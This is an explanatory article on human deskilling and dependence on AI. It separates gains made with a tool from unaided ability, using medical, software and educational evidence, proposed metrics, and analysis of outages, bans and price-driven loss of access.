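# Human skill loss and dependence on AI, as distinct from gains in capability

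## Skill, automation and why AI raises the question again

Skill loss through automation is the decline of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken over some or all of it. In a wider sense, it includes newcomers' failure to learn a task because a machine already does it. Researchers have worried about this since the first office computers. AI has revived the subject because people now hand over work that is mostly thinking, such as reading scans, writing software or diagnosing patients. They often do this work faster and better with AI, but they haven't necessarily become better at it themselves, and some may be getting worse.

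The gains from AI are well measured in breast screening. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, randomly assigned 105,934 women to that routine or to one that included AI. A commercial program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that the program highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologist. Radiologists working this way found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the usual routine, and did 44% less reading, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*,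 a review of AI in diagnosis. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common than under the usual routine (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), and fewer of them were advanced or aggressive, the trial team said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Those numbers measure assisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task with the AI available. They don't measure unaided performance, which here means how well the same radiologists would read mammograms without the program after some years of using it. Unaided performance could decline if each radiologist now reads fewer scans and so gets less practice. It could also improve, because a program that marks a faint tumour may teach the reader to spot the next one. Only one of the nine primary studies behind Sánchez's review tested doctors without the AI after they had got used to working with it. That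 study, on colonoscopy, found that their detection rate had fallen.

### Skill, practice and offloading

A skill is a learned ability to do a kind of task reliably, including in cases that differ from the ones a person learned on. Much of it never takes the form of rules. An experienced doctor can recognise many illnesses at a glance because she has built up what medical educators call illness scripts over years of seeing cases. These are mental summaries of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how the disease shows.

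Practice builds and maintains a skill, but it requires more than being present while the work gets done. In *Ontological deskilling*, the immunologist Germenis (2026) says that clinicians who delegate a task to a machine miss out on repetition, correction and consolidation. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before forming a view of the case has made no attempt of their own to correct, and so learns little from finding out whether the AI was right, even though they have handled the case and signed it off.

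Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task requires. It is common and mostly sensible, though it can have drawbacks. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way, as the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila points out in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, and most drivers seem to accept this loss.

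Skill loss matters to other people when they rely on human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system with the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. An employer can grant the authority but not the skill that the ability depends on. A radiologist who checks an AI-scored scan protects the patient only if they would notice a bad score. Automation tends to take away the practice people need to notice errors, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

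### Two older meanings of deskilling

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith, popularized the word deskilling. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) he argued that employers redesign jobs so that they need less skill. Managers break a craft into standard steps, move the planning into an office and leave workers to carry out instructions. The firm no longer pays a craftsman's wage for steps that don't need a craftsman, and the workers are easier to replace. A machinist who used to decide how to cut a part ends up tending a machine that runs someone else's program. Braverman thought control mattered as much as cost, because workers who alone know how to do a job can influence how fast it gets done.

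Deskilling in Braverman's sense is a change in a job, and it can happen without any worker losing skills. Crowston and Bolici use the word this way in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, for cases where the work left to humans needs less skill than the original job did. One of their examples is a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that followed their chats and suggested useful documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced gained very little. Crowston and Bolici call this deskilling because a worker no longer needs to be as skilled to perform at a high level, though the novices might reasonably call it a gain in capability.

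Automation can also make a job more skilled. Crowston and Bolici describe a credit-card sales operation in which an AI telephone system did the dull first step of finding out who was interested, leaving the harder part to human agents. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions nobody had trained them for. In a 1984 review of the evidence on computers, Paul Attewell and James Rule found both deskilling and upgrading but could not easily tell which was more common. These findings make it hard to read Braverman as describing a general law, but they count less against the narrower claim that managers have a choice and that some choose the cheaper, simpler job.

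Deskilling also has a psychological meaning, in which a person's own ability fades through disuse. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degradation of competencies a person already had, owing to reduced practice. Rinta-Kahila's research describes a case from before the current AI boom, in which a group of accountants had relied on highly automated software for more than a decade. When their company replaced it with a less automated product, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No one else in the firm knew how to do them either, so the organisation had also lost the ability.

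The two kinds of deskilling reinforce each other. A simplified job offers less practice, so the worker's ability fades, which gives the firm another reason to simplify the job. Either kind can also occur without the other. The dangerous case is when a worker has lost a skill that the job still requires, perhaps only a few times a year.

Current writing on AI in medicine mostly uses "deskilling" in the psychological sense. The 22 papers in the systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so they record what people expected or feared and contain few tests of what anyone could do. The papers also differ on whether over-reliance on AI causes deskilling or deskilling causes over-reliance.

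### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Both older meanings assume that somebody had the skill to begin with. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which one would have learned it. Natali and colleagues describe nearly the same thing under the name "upskilling inhibition". They note that medical training gives novices harder cases and more independence step by step, and that a system that always has the answer ready can remove those steps. Kevin Crowston told Scientific American that people in this position perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". A junior software engineer who commented on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport applied the word never-skilling to their own career. The engineer had earned a good reputation on the team with quick AI-assisted prototypes, but had skipped the uncomfortable practice and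 was now struggling to get a more senior job elsewhere.

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. A tester can compare a veteran's results with their earlier ones, but a trainee has no earlier results. The tester has to compare the trainee with people who trained without AI, and there are fewer of them every year.

Mis-skilling means learning a tool's errors as if they were correct. Suppose a program regularly misses one unusual kind of lesion, and a trainee learns what "normal" looks like from scans the program has cleared. The trainee will miss that lesion too, with or without the program, and will still feel competent. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong, which occurs only when the system is present. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the health-information company Wolters Kluwer Health, described all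 three risks to Healthcare Dive: clinicians may fail to develop core skills, learn tasks incorrectly, or lose abilities they had. He added that researchers have not yet studied the problem extensively among clinicians.

Some skills are no great loss. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) suggests calling deskilling "unlearning" when a person chooses to give up a skill that no longer has any value to them, and thinks it matters a good deal who gets to make that choice.

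### What is different about current AI

Earlier tools such as the accountants' software and satnavs each replaced one skill and left related skills in use. A single language model can summarise research, draft a letter, write code and propose a diagnosis. Rinta-Kahila calls generative AI the first technology to automate "various cognitive faculties around thinking and interpretation". When a narrow tool took over one mental task, the worker usually spent the time on another and kept practising the skills that task required. That may stop happening when the same tool can also do the second task.

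Current systems also deliver conclusions. Sánchez distinguishes conventional medical instruments, which supply data that the clinician must interpret, from AI systems, which supply the interpretation as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of risk. This distinction is a reason to doubt optimists' comparison of medical AI to the stethoscope, which extended doctors' abilities without replacing them. Doctors must interpret heart sounds to get anything from a stethoscope, so using it exercises that skill. The difference is one of degree, since a satnav's route is also a conclusion, but few older tools offered conclusions on matters that professionals had spent a decade learning to judge for themselves.

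Agents are AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. They have advanced furthest in software. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* reports his survey of more than 300 developers, most of whom had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. One senior engineer told him in January that a week's work now took two days. Months later the engineer wrote again to say that features he had built with the agent had twice crashed his company's product, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened a third time. He knew he should review the agent's code carefully, but code one hasn't written is hard to understand, and the review was easy to skip when he was under pressure to work faster. He now writes most of his code by hand again.

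His trouble was partly in understanding a particular piece of software, which is different from losing the general ability to program. Other developers do report losing that ability. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, some say they can no longer do their jobs as well as they used to. Futurism quotes one engineer from that reporting who, despite many years' experience, forgot how to do a familiar piece of web programming and felt "back before I ever wrote a single line of code". *Stack Underflow*, a New Atlantis essay on the craft of coding, compares the engineer's old role to that of a bricklayer, electrician and project supervisor in one, and the new role to that of a mere commandant. The essayist wonders how well such people will supervise once they lose the skills AI replaces. These accounts all come from people with a complaint. One developer who answered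 Newport had built many new projects with an agent since the start of the year, had a second AI check the first one's work, and reported that everything was running fine.

### How many people use it, and how many worry

Medicine has the best recent figures on AI use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice in early 2026, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Much of this use is reading and paperwork. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. An Elsevier survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries found lower use, with 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses using AI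 at work, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*.

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) is the source of the most quoted figures on worry about skill loss. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026, and 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses said they were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, as did 68% of patients in a parallel sample. With groups this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be chance, and Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI product for clinical decisions. Still, the much larger American Medical Association survey also found that 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, with more pronounced worry among those with less than ten years in practice. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily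 fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey, in which physicians' use of AI had risen sharply while they worried about its effect on newer employees.

Doctors' worry about losing skills does not show that they are losing them, and their use of AI has grown despite it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, the share of doctors using AI at work several times a day rose from 10% to 38% in a year. More than 90% of clinicians surveyed thought it important for human experts to validate the sources behind AI-generated content. Together, the answers suggest that clinicians rely on expert judgement as a safeguard but suspect that it is eroding.

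This raises three questions. The first is what separates a gain in capability from dependence, since the two can look the same while the tool is running. Tsipursky (2026) argues in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that productivity figures may justify using the tool but don't show whether the person has become more capable. The second question concerns societies, which may come to run systems and act on results that hardly any of their members understand. The third is how people can keep the skill to oversee automated systems while those systems do the work that used to teach it.

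## Performance with a tool and ability without it

Telling a gain in capability from dependence takes three measurements and one estimate:

- U0 is how well a person does a task unaided before starting to use AI.
- A is how well the person does it with AI.
- U1 is how well the person does it unaided after a period of using AI.
- C1 is how well the person would by then have done it unaided if they had never used AI.

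The unit can be a test score, an accuracy rate or the number of cancers found per thousand scans, as long as it is the same for all four. Only C1 can't be measured directly, because nobody can spend the same year both using AI and not using it. Researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group, preferably randomly assigned, that does the same work without AI over the same period.

The capability gain (A minus U0) is how much the tool improves performance at the start. The skill change (U1 minus U0) is how much the person's unaided ability changes over time, and a negative change is deskilling in the psychological sense. The withdrawal loss (A minus U1) is how much performance drops when the tool is taken away. The forgone learning (C1 minus U1) is how far the person ends up behind where work without AI would have taken them.

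Suppose an insurance assessor judges 70 of 100 test claims correctly, and 85 once her employer gives her an AI system. A year later the employer switches the system off for a day and tests her again, and she gets 60 right. Her capability gain is 15, her skill change is minus 10 and her withdrawal loss is 25. The withdrawal loss equals the gain minus the skill change, so it exceeds the gain whenever skill has fallen. (This assumes that A has stayed at 85. If the system has improved since, or the assessor has become worse at catching its mistakes, the employer needs to measure A again.)

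Suppose that assessors at a similar firm without AI went from 70 to 74 over the same year. If 74 is a fair estimate of her C1, her forgone learning is 14 points, the 10 she lost plus the 4 she never gained. With the system she scores 85, which is 11 points more than she would have reached without it. Her manager, who sees 85 with the system and 60 without, may conclude that it adds 25 points. Each point of skill she loses adds a point to the manager's error.

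### How the quantities come apart

The table adds two more invented people to the assessor.

| Case | U0 | A | U1 | C1 | Capability gain | Skill change | Withdrawal loss | Forgone learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance assessor | 70 | 85 | 60 | 74 | 15 | −10 | 25 | 14 |
| Traveller with a translation app | 5 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Student who practises with AI | 40 | 80 | 55 | 65 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

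The traveller is spending a week in Hungary. If her phone dies, her performance drops by 75 points, three times as much as the assessor's would, but she hasn't lost any skill because she never knew Hungarian. She depends on the app if she has no phrasebook or bilingual friend. If she had moved to Budapest and used the app for five years, U0, A and U1 might be the same, but C1 would be higher because most people who live somewhere that long without an app learn a good deal of the language. If she would have reached 50 without the app, her forgone learning is 45.

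The student has the same withdrawal loss as the assessor, although he has improved by 15 points and she has declined by 10. His improvement doesn't show that AI helped him learn, since he would have reached 65 without it. A teacher comparing his September and June marks would see steady progress and no reason to worry. Detecting the shortfall requires a comparison group, which an experiment in school mathematics included.

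A withdrawal loss also grows when the tool gets better. If an update lifts the assessor's score with AI from 85 to 95, her withdrawal loss rises from 25 to 35, though her own skill hasn't changed. A large withdrawal loss is a good reason to plan for outages, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost ability. Even a negative skill change may have a cause other than the tool. A surgeon near retirement may get slower over ten years whatever tools she uses, and if C1 has fallen as far as U1, her forgone learning is zero.

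Most published results concern the first of the four differences, the capability gain. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, estimated that gain but not the other three differences.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Educational psychologists made a similar distinction for desktop computers. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated what people can do in partnership with a computer from what the partnership leaves behind in them. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) gave the distinction its best-known form in *Partners in Cognition*. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is working with it, and effects *of* a technology, which the three researchers called a "cognitive residue", appear later, when the person is working without it.

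The effect with a tool is the capability gain. The effect of a tool is the difference that using it has made to unaided performance, which is U1 minus C1. Forgone learning is the same quantity with the sign reversed. U1 minus U0 equals the effect of the tool only if the person's unaided performance would not have changed without the tool.

Salomon proposed two ways a tool could have a lasting effect on its user. One is skill stretching, in which the tool makes new demands and the user's skill grows to meet them. The other is internalisation, which he took from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which people come to do in their heads what they first did with outside help. Both describe how a tool might improve someone, but the main worry about AI is that it takes demands away. Neither mechanism covers that case, though it's easy to imagine the first working in reverse, with the user's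 skill shrinking as the tool demands less.

According to Salomon and colleagues, both the effects with a technology and the effects of it depend on the user's "mindful engagement". In an earlier account, Salomon wrote that the user's goals and the setting also matter. Two analysts can therefore produce the same report with the same program, one trying to learn the method and the other just trying to finish, and differ greatly a year later in what they can do without it.

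*Partners in Cognition* also asked whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. Two years later one of its three authors, Perkins, gave a fairly radical answer in *Person-plus* (1993). He described a student with a well-organised notebook on the Norman Conquest. Perkins preferred to treat the student and notebook as one system, the "person-plus", and to count some of the notebook's contents as part of what that system has learned, whereas most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head. If the student can find an idea quickly, he argued, it makes little difference whether it is in the notebook or in memory. He admitted that the two aren't fully interchangeable, but he thought schools were wrong to let pupils study with every kind of reference book and then examine them with little more than pencil and paper.

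U1 is relevant even if Perkins is right, because his criterion is whether a person has ready access to the knowledge, and U1 measures what happens when part of that access fails. How much this matters depends on how likely the failure is and how serious its consequences would be. People who hold that a notebook or phone can literally be part of someone's mind face the same practical question.

Perkins's argument does help settle what "unaided" should mean. He described an engineer designing a bridge with tables of material strengths, building regulations, a calculator, drawings and design software, usually as part of a team. Testing this engineer with none of these would show little about the effect of AI. U0 and U1 should measure performance without the AI but with everything else the person would normally have. Otherwise the test mixes up dependence on AI with dependence on the strength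 tables, which engineers have had for generations.

How much a tool improves performance depends on the user as well as the tool. Perkins used the name "fingertip effect" for the belief that people will exploit a tool as soon as it is within reach, and he thought the evidence was against it. Students who got word processors used them mainly to fix spelling, grammar and small points of style, and to make nice printouts. Experienced writers used them to reorganise whole texts, which they had already been doing by hand with more effort. They got more out of the machine because of a skill they had learned without it. If that holds for AI, a person whose unaided skill fades may eventually do worse with the tool as well.

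### Whether a tool amplifies the person

Cole and Griffin (1980), in *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered*, thought it misleading to speak of a gain in capability, because this suggests that the tool has made the person stronger. They were responding to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who had described the techniques that a culture hands down as amplifiers of people's mental powers. An electronic amplifier makes a signal larger without otherwise changing it. Cole and Griffin asked whether a pencil does the same for the memory of a sixth-grader who uses it to remember a long list of words. She will easily remember more than a college student who has no pencil, but she does it by writing the words down and reading them back, which is a different activity from holding them in her head, as the student must. The pencil has changed how she does the task without making her memory any stronger.

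Cole and Griffin made the same point about hunting. Hunters with rifles will shoot more deer than hunters with bows who are equally good at finding deer, but that doesn't mean the rifles have given their owners a greater "killing ability" that they keep when the rifle is at home. They did allow that each weapon might teach different things. A bow hunter has to get closer to the deer, and someone who has learned to do that still knows how without the bow.

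The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins built on their argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Cognitive Artifacts* (1999). A cognitive artifact is a physical object that people make to help them think, such as a calendar, a shopping list or a computer. Hutchins argued that such objects seem to amplify ability only when one looks at the result. Someone who writes a note and reads it later is using different skills to do a memory task. He added that the skills people often use with an artifact tend to become highly developed, while the skills it displaces may atrophy.

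This gives a rough way to predict the skill change. Each tool exercises some skills and leaves others unused, so its effect on U1 depends on how much the skills it exercises overlap with those the unaided task requires. A programmer who spends a year directing an AI agent gets plenty of practice at writing specifications and judging whether a feature works, but very little at tracing a bug through code line by line. If the agent goes down and the programmer has to find a bug, most of that year's practice is of limited help.

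Levinson (2023) still describes the slide rule, the abacus and the computer as devices that amplify the mind. That description is harmless for many purposes, and even Cole and Griffin accepted that a tool can amplify the product of someone's work. But it becomes misleading when people take a good product as evidence of what the person can do without the tool. Hutchins accused cognitive science of a "category error" of this sort, in which it mistook the properties of a person interacting with the world for properties of whatever is inside the person. An employer who hires a programmer based on an AI-assisted portfolio makes a similar mistake, unless the programmer will have the same AI on the job.

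### Complementary and competitive tools

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sorted tools by how much ability their users keep when the tools are taken away. In an essay for Nautilus he called the abacus a complementary cognitive artifact, because expert users can calculate on an imagined abacus without the physical beads. He put slide rules in the same class, along with maps, which cartographers memorise. He called the mechanical calculator, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems competitive artifacts. They make people more effective while in use, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

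Krakauer's two classes of tool, complementary and competitive, differ in their effect on unaided performance. With practice on a complementary tool, unaided performance (U1) rises towards performance with the tool (A), so the withdrawal loss shrinks. With a competitive tool, U1 stays at its starting level (U0) or falls below it, so the withdrawal loss is at least as large as the capability gain.

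In a 2016 response for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher suggested why the abacus and the calculator differ so much. An abacus user moves the beads according to rules, sees each step and can learn to reproduce the method. A calculator doesn't show the steps, so a person can use it to get 1,237 × 456 a thousand times without learning how to do the multiplication alone.

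The calculator fits Krakauer's competitive class well for long multiplication. It can also be complementary for estimation, because a pupil who guesses the rough size of each answer before pressing the keys sees immediately how far off the guess was, and will probably get better at estimating. A user who never estimates first gets only the competitive effect.

Maps are less clearly complementary than Krakauer suggested, because what people learn from a map depends on how they use it. A visitor who walks around Lisbon with a paper map has to match streets to lines and keep track of which way is north, and after a few days she may not need the map. Her companion, who just follows her, benefits from the same map but couldn't find the hotel alone. Similarly, a driver could study the route on a satellite navigation screen before leaving and then turn off the voice, though few do. Krakauer himself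 said that a tool becomes dispensable only "after repeated practice and training", and his examples are mostly experts.

The same chatbot can fall into different classes in Krakauer's scheme, depending on how someone uses it. Suppose a student has twenty algebra problems and copies the chatbot's answers to the first ten. His performance is excellent, but he is no better at algebra. For the other ten, he tries each problem first, asks for a hint only when he is stuck, and then finishes it himself. He makes more mistakes and takes longer, but he is attempting problems and having his errors corrected, which is how people learn algebra from a human tutor.

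So the classification depends mainly on how the tool is used, but the tool determines which uses are possible and which are easy. A chatbot can give a student a hint, which a pocket calculator can't, but it can also give a complete answer on request, so the student has to decide against asking for one every time he gets stuck. Software designers can change how easy each use is. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, cites evidence that people rely less uncritically on AI advice when they must explain or justify a decision before accepting the advice, even though they find this less convenient.

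In Yan and Gašević's theory, assisted work turns into lasting ability when learners choose what to delegate, check the output and rework it into something they can use on their own. Some learners accept the AI's text almost unchanged, some make cosmetic changes and some rewrite it heavily for their own purposes. Yan and Gašević judge learning by whether the learner can explain the work, adapt it and apply it elsewhere with less support. By that standard, a U1 test that only repeats familiar problems is too easy, because someone can remember a worked answer without being able to handle a new case.

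Danaher doubted that two classes were enough and suggested a spectrum. He also pointed out that Krakauer's complementary tools resemble training wheels, which a child uses for a while and then takes off. But practice has not made his own notepad and pen unnecessary. He still thinks much better with them than without, yet they don't seem to replace his thinking.

The four quantities can't explain that difference. Judged by scores alone, the notepad looks like a competitive tool, with a lasting withdrawal loss and little skill change. But the result still depends heavily on the user's ability. A good philosopher and a poor one will write very different arguments in a notepad, whereas both will get 564,072 from the calculator. One way to test an AI system for this is to give it to people whose unaided scores differ widely. If they all finish with the same score, the system is doing the task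 and their own ability no longer affects the result.

### An attempt to measure amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, tried to turn these distinctions into measurements. By amplification they mean that a person and an AI together do better than either could alone, while the person's own ability holds steady or improves. Delegation means that the person hands over more and more of the reasoning. Their formulas use Q_H for the human's performance alone, Q_A for the AI's performance alone and Q_HA for the two together. (Q_HA is therefore the A of the four quantities, and Q_A is something new.) They define four measures:

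- The Cognitive Amplification Index is CAI* = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A), the proportion by which the pair beats the better of the two working alone.
- The Dependency Ratio is D = Q_A / Q_HA.
- The Human Reliance Index is HRI = 1 − D, which despite its name stands for the human's share of the result.
- The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is HCDR = (Q_H(t2) − Q_H(t1)) / (t2 − t1), the change in unaided performance between two tests, divided by the time between them.

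Di Santi and Florida give the example of an operator who uses sensor signals to find the cause of a fault. The operator alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 92%. CAI* is (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 0.15, so the pair does 15% better than the AI alone. D is 0.80 / 0.92, or about 0.87, and HRI is about 0.13. Their rule of thumb is that a D between 0.8 and 1 means the AI dominates and there is a risk of delegation.

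Including the AI's solo score improves on the four quantities, because the capability gain, A minus U0, doesn't show whether the AI would have done just as well alone. If it would have, a gain of 15 points is less impressive. The drift rate is the change in skill per unit of time, and measuring it requires a test with the AI switched off, which most studies leave out.

The Dependency Ratio is weaker. Whenever the AI alone is better than the human alone, CAI* equals 1/D − 1, so the two measures give the same information. (In the example, 1/0.87 − 1 is 0.15.) D also penalises good AI. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, an AI that is right 90% of the time has a D of at least 0.9, even if the human catches every error. Di Santi and Florida call the bands heuristic, and the bands are probably not useful for strong systems.

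Di Santi and Florida tested the measures on 1,000 simulated agents, each with six skills. The agents learned nearly fifty times as fast when they worked alone as when they used AI, and lost skill through repeated reliance on it. Some groups always used AI, some never did, and some used it about half the time. Di Santi and Florida present the simulation as a check on whether the measures can tell these patterns apart, and say it can't estimate how fast real people lose skill.

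Even as a check on the drift rate, the simulation gave a poor result. Agents that always used AI ended up with very little skill, but their average drift was −0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039 between runs, in the one configuration for which the paper compares all three groups. Agents that never used AI had an average drift of 0.0001. The likely reason is that Di Santi and Florida averaged the measures over a window at the end of each run, when the delegating agents had little skill left to lose. They recommend that organisations maximise joint performance on condition that the drift rate is zero or higher, but a workforce that had lost its skills years earlier would meet that condition. Comparing U1 with a U0 measured before the AI arrived would avoid the problem.

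The simulation's main finding about amplification reflects its equations more than how people behave. At first, the human-AI pair never beat the better of its two members under any settings, because the program set the output of an agent using AI roughly equal to the AI's own. The agent's remaining skill made no difference. Di Santi and Florida then changed the rule to Q_A + αQ_HQ_A, which adds a bonus that grows with the human's skill, and amplification appeared in 556 of 1,215 runs. It never appeared when the AI's reliability was 0.9, the highest they tried, because that left so little room for improvement. They reasonably conclude that preserving people's skills won't improve the joint result unless the work is set up to use those skills. But they built this conclusion into the rule, and it would take an experiment with real workers to find out how large α is, or whether the bonus takes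 that form.

None of the four measures corresponds to C1. A drift rate of zero or more counts as a sign of amplification, so the student who went from 40 to 55 meets that criterion, and the measure doesn't detect his missing 10 points. The simulation's data could have revealed such a shortfall, because agents that never used AI faced the same conditions as those that did. A company could make the same comparison by keeping some comparable staff off the system for a year, though it would forgo the gain from their using it.

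## When dependence is a loss and when it is not

A large withdrawal loss doesn't show that anyone is worse off. The traveller in Hungary would do 75 points worse without her translation app, but leaving it at home would be silly. Most people would also starve without farmers, and few of them take up farming as a precaution. To argue that dependence on AI does harm, a critic needs four premises:

1. The tool may fail, change, rise in price or be withdrawn.
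2. The user can't rebuild the skill in time.
3. Nobody else at hand has the skill.
4. The skill is worth something beyond its output, for example in judging the tool, in bargaining or in running one's own life.

Losing a tool does serious harm only if the user can't relearn the skill in time and can't find someone else who has it. If a firm's payroll software breaks, for example, the firm can still pay its staff if a retired bookkeeper nearby can do the payroll by hand. A skill can also be worth keeping for reasons other than its output, even if the tool never fails.

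### Outages, bans and price rises

AI services fail often. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, catalogued 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Users can usually switch to a competitor, but on 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Grok's developer reported a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners who also rely on it, but nobody had confirmed a common cause.

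Governments and suppliers also cut off access on purpose. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a US export-control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). The government wanted to keep foreigners from using the models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). In August OpenAI proposed 12 November as the date for withdrawing its models from the coding tool Cursor, because SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker, according to the technology blog Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026).

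Price can have a similar effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* that the bank Citi switched off its employees' access to the newest Claude and ChatGPT models in June, after its AI bill began to depend on usage. Employees kept the cheaper models, so they lost some capability but could still work with AI.

The first premise is therefore true of current AI. The measured effects of losing access to it have mostly been modest, though. The best-studied case is Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software over the first two business days. People still quote that figure,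 but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the study with a revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers in Italy and three other countries. It found that experienced developers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as fixing bugs during the block, but less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in its first two days.

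Beginners may have gained because they no longer had to fix ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. This explanation is unlikely to hold for today's models, which are far better at programming. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers the whole ban, reports that Italian open-source developers' productivity fell by 6.4% and returned to earlier levels once the ban ended. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban, and that the gap between the share prices buyers offered and sellers asked widened.

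Outages are another natural experiment. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Singapore Management University's description of research by the accounting professor Cheng Qiang and two colleagues. Less trading isn't obviously a harm. Wu studied Ethereum blockchain accounts that run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67% of its normal level. It was 66% two days later and then rebounded, which suggests that developers postponed much of the work. Programs already running kept trading as usual. An outage may therefore hardly affect a firm that uses AI to write its software, but it halts a firm that relies on AI to make each decision.

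None of these studies shows what would happen after years of dependence. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and Italians could still use rival tools or bypass the block. More encouragingly, Wu also mentions that customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when the assistant went down.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, accepted lower-quality writing and misjudged how long things would take. These were mostly inconveniences. But one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She could have declined to join the study, but users can't choose when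 a service fails.

### Four kinds of dependence

People are unlikely to lose access to calculators. They are cheap, many are solar-powered, and no supplier can switch them off remotely. If they all disappeared, most adults could relearn long multiplication from a book within days. Number sense is still useful for catching slips, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns £400 into £4,000, so schools teach arithmetic before introducing calculators.

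The harm from losing a skill depends on where people need it as well as on what the skill is. Satellite navigation can fail, because phones run out of power and an enemy can jam the signal. A driver who gets lost can read the road signs or ask someone, and will probably arrive half an hour late. On a warship the same failure could be fatal, and the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because of the threat to GPS.

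A patient who relies on a specialist's diagnosis never had the skill to make it and couldn't learn it in time. This dependence is deep but usually harmless, because there are other specialists. The patient needs to understand enough to choose between treatments, but not to read the scan. The dependence becomes harmful if every specialist relies on the same AI and none can diagnose without it, because the whole profession has then lost the skill.

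An AI agent that runs a firm's accounts can meet all four premises. Suppose a wholesaler with forty employees has an agent pay invoices, chase debts and file tax returns. The firm's accountant checks the agent's work for two years, then leaves, and the owner doesn't replace her. In the third year, the company that provides the agent goes out of business a week before the tax deadline. The owner can hire an accountant, since plenty of people still understand double-entry bookkeeping, but nobody knows why the agent wrote off one customer's debt or gave another an extra sixty days to pay. It may take the new accountant months to work this out.

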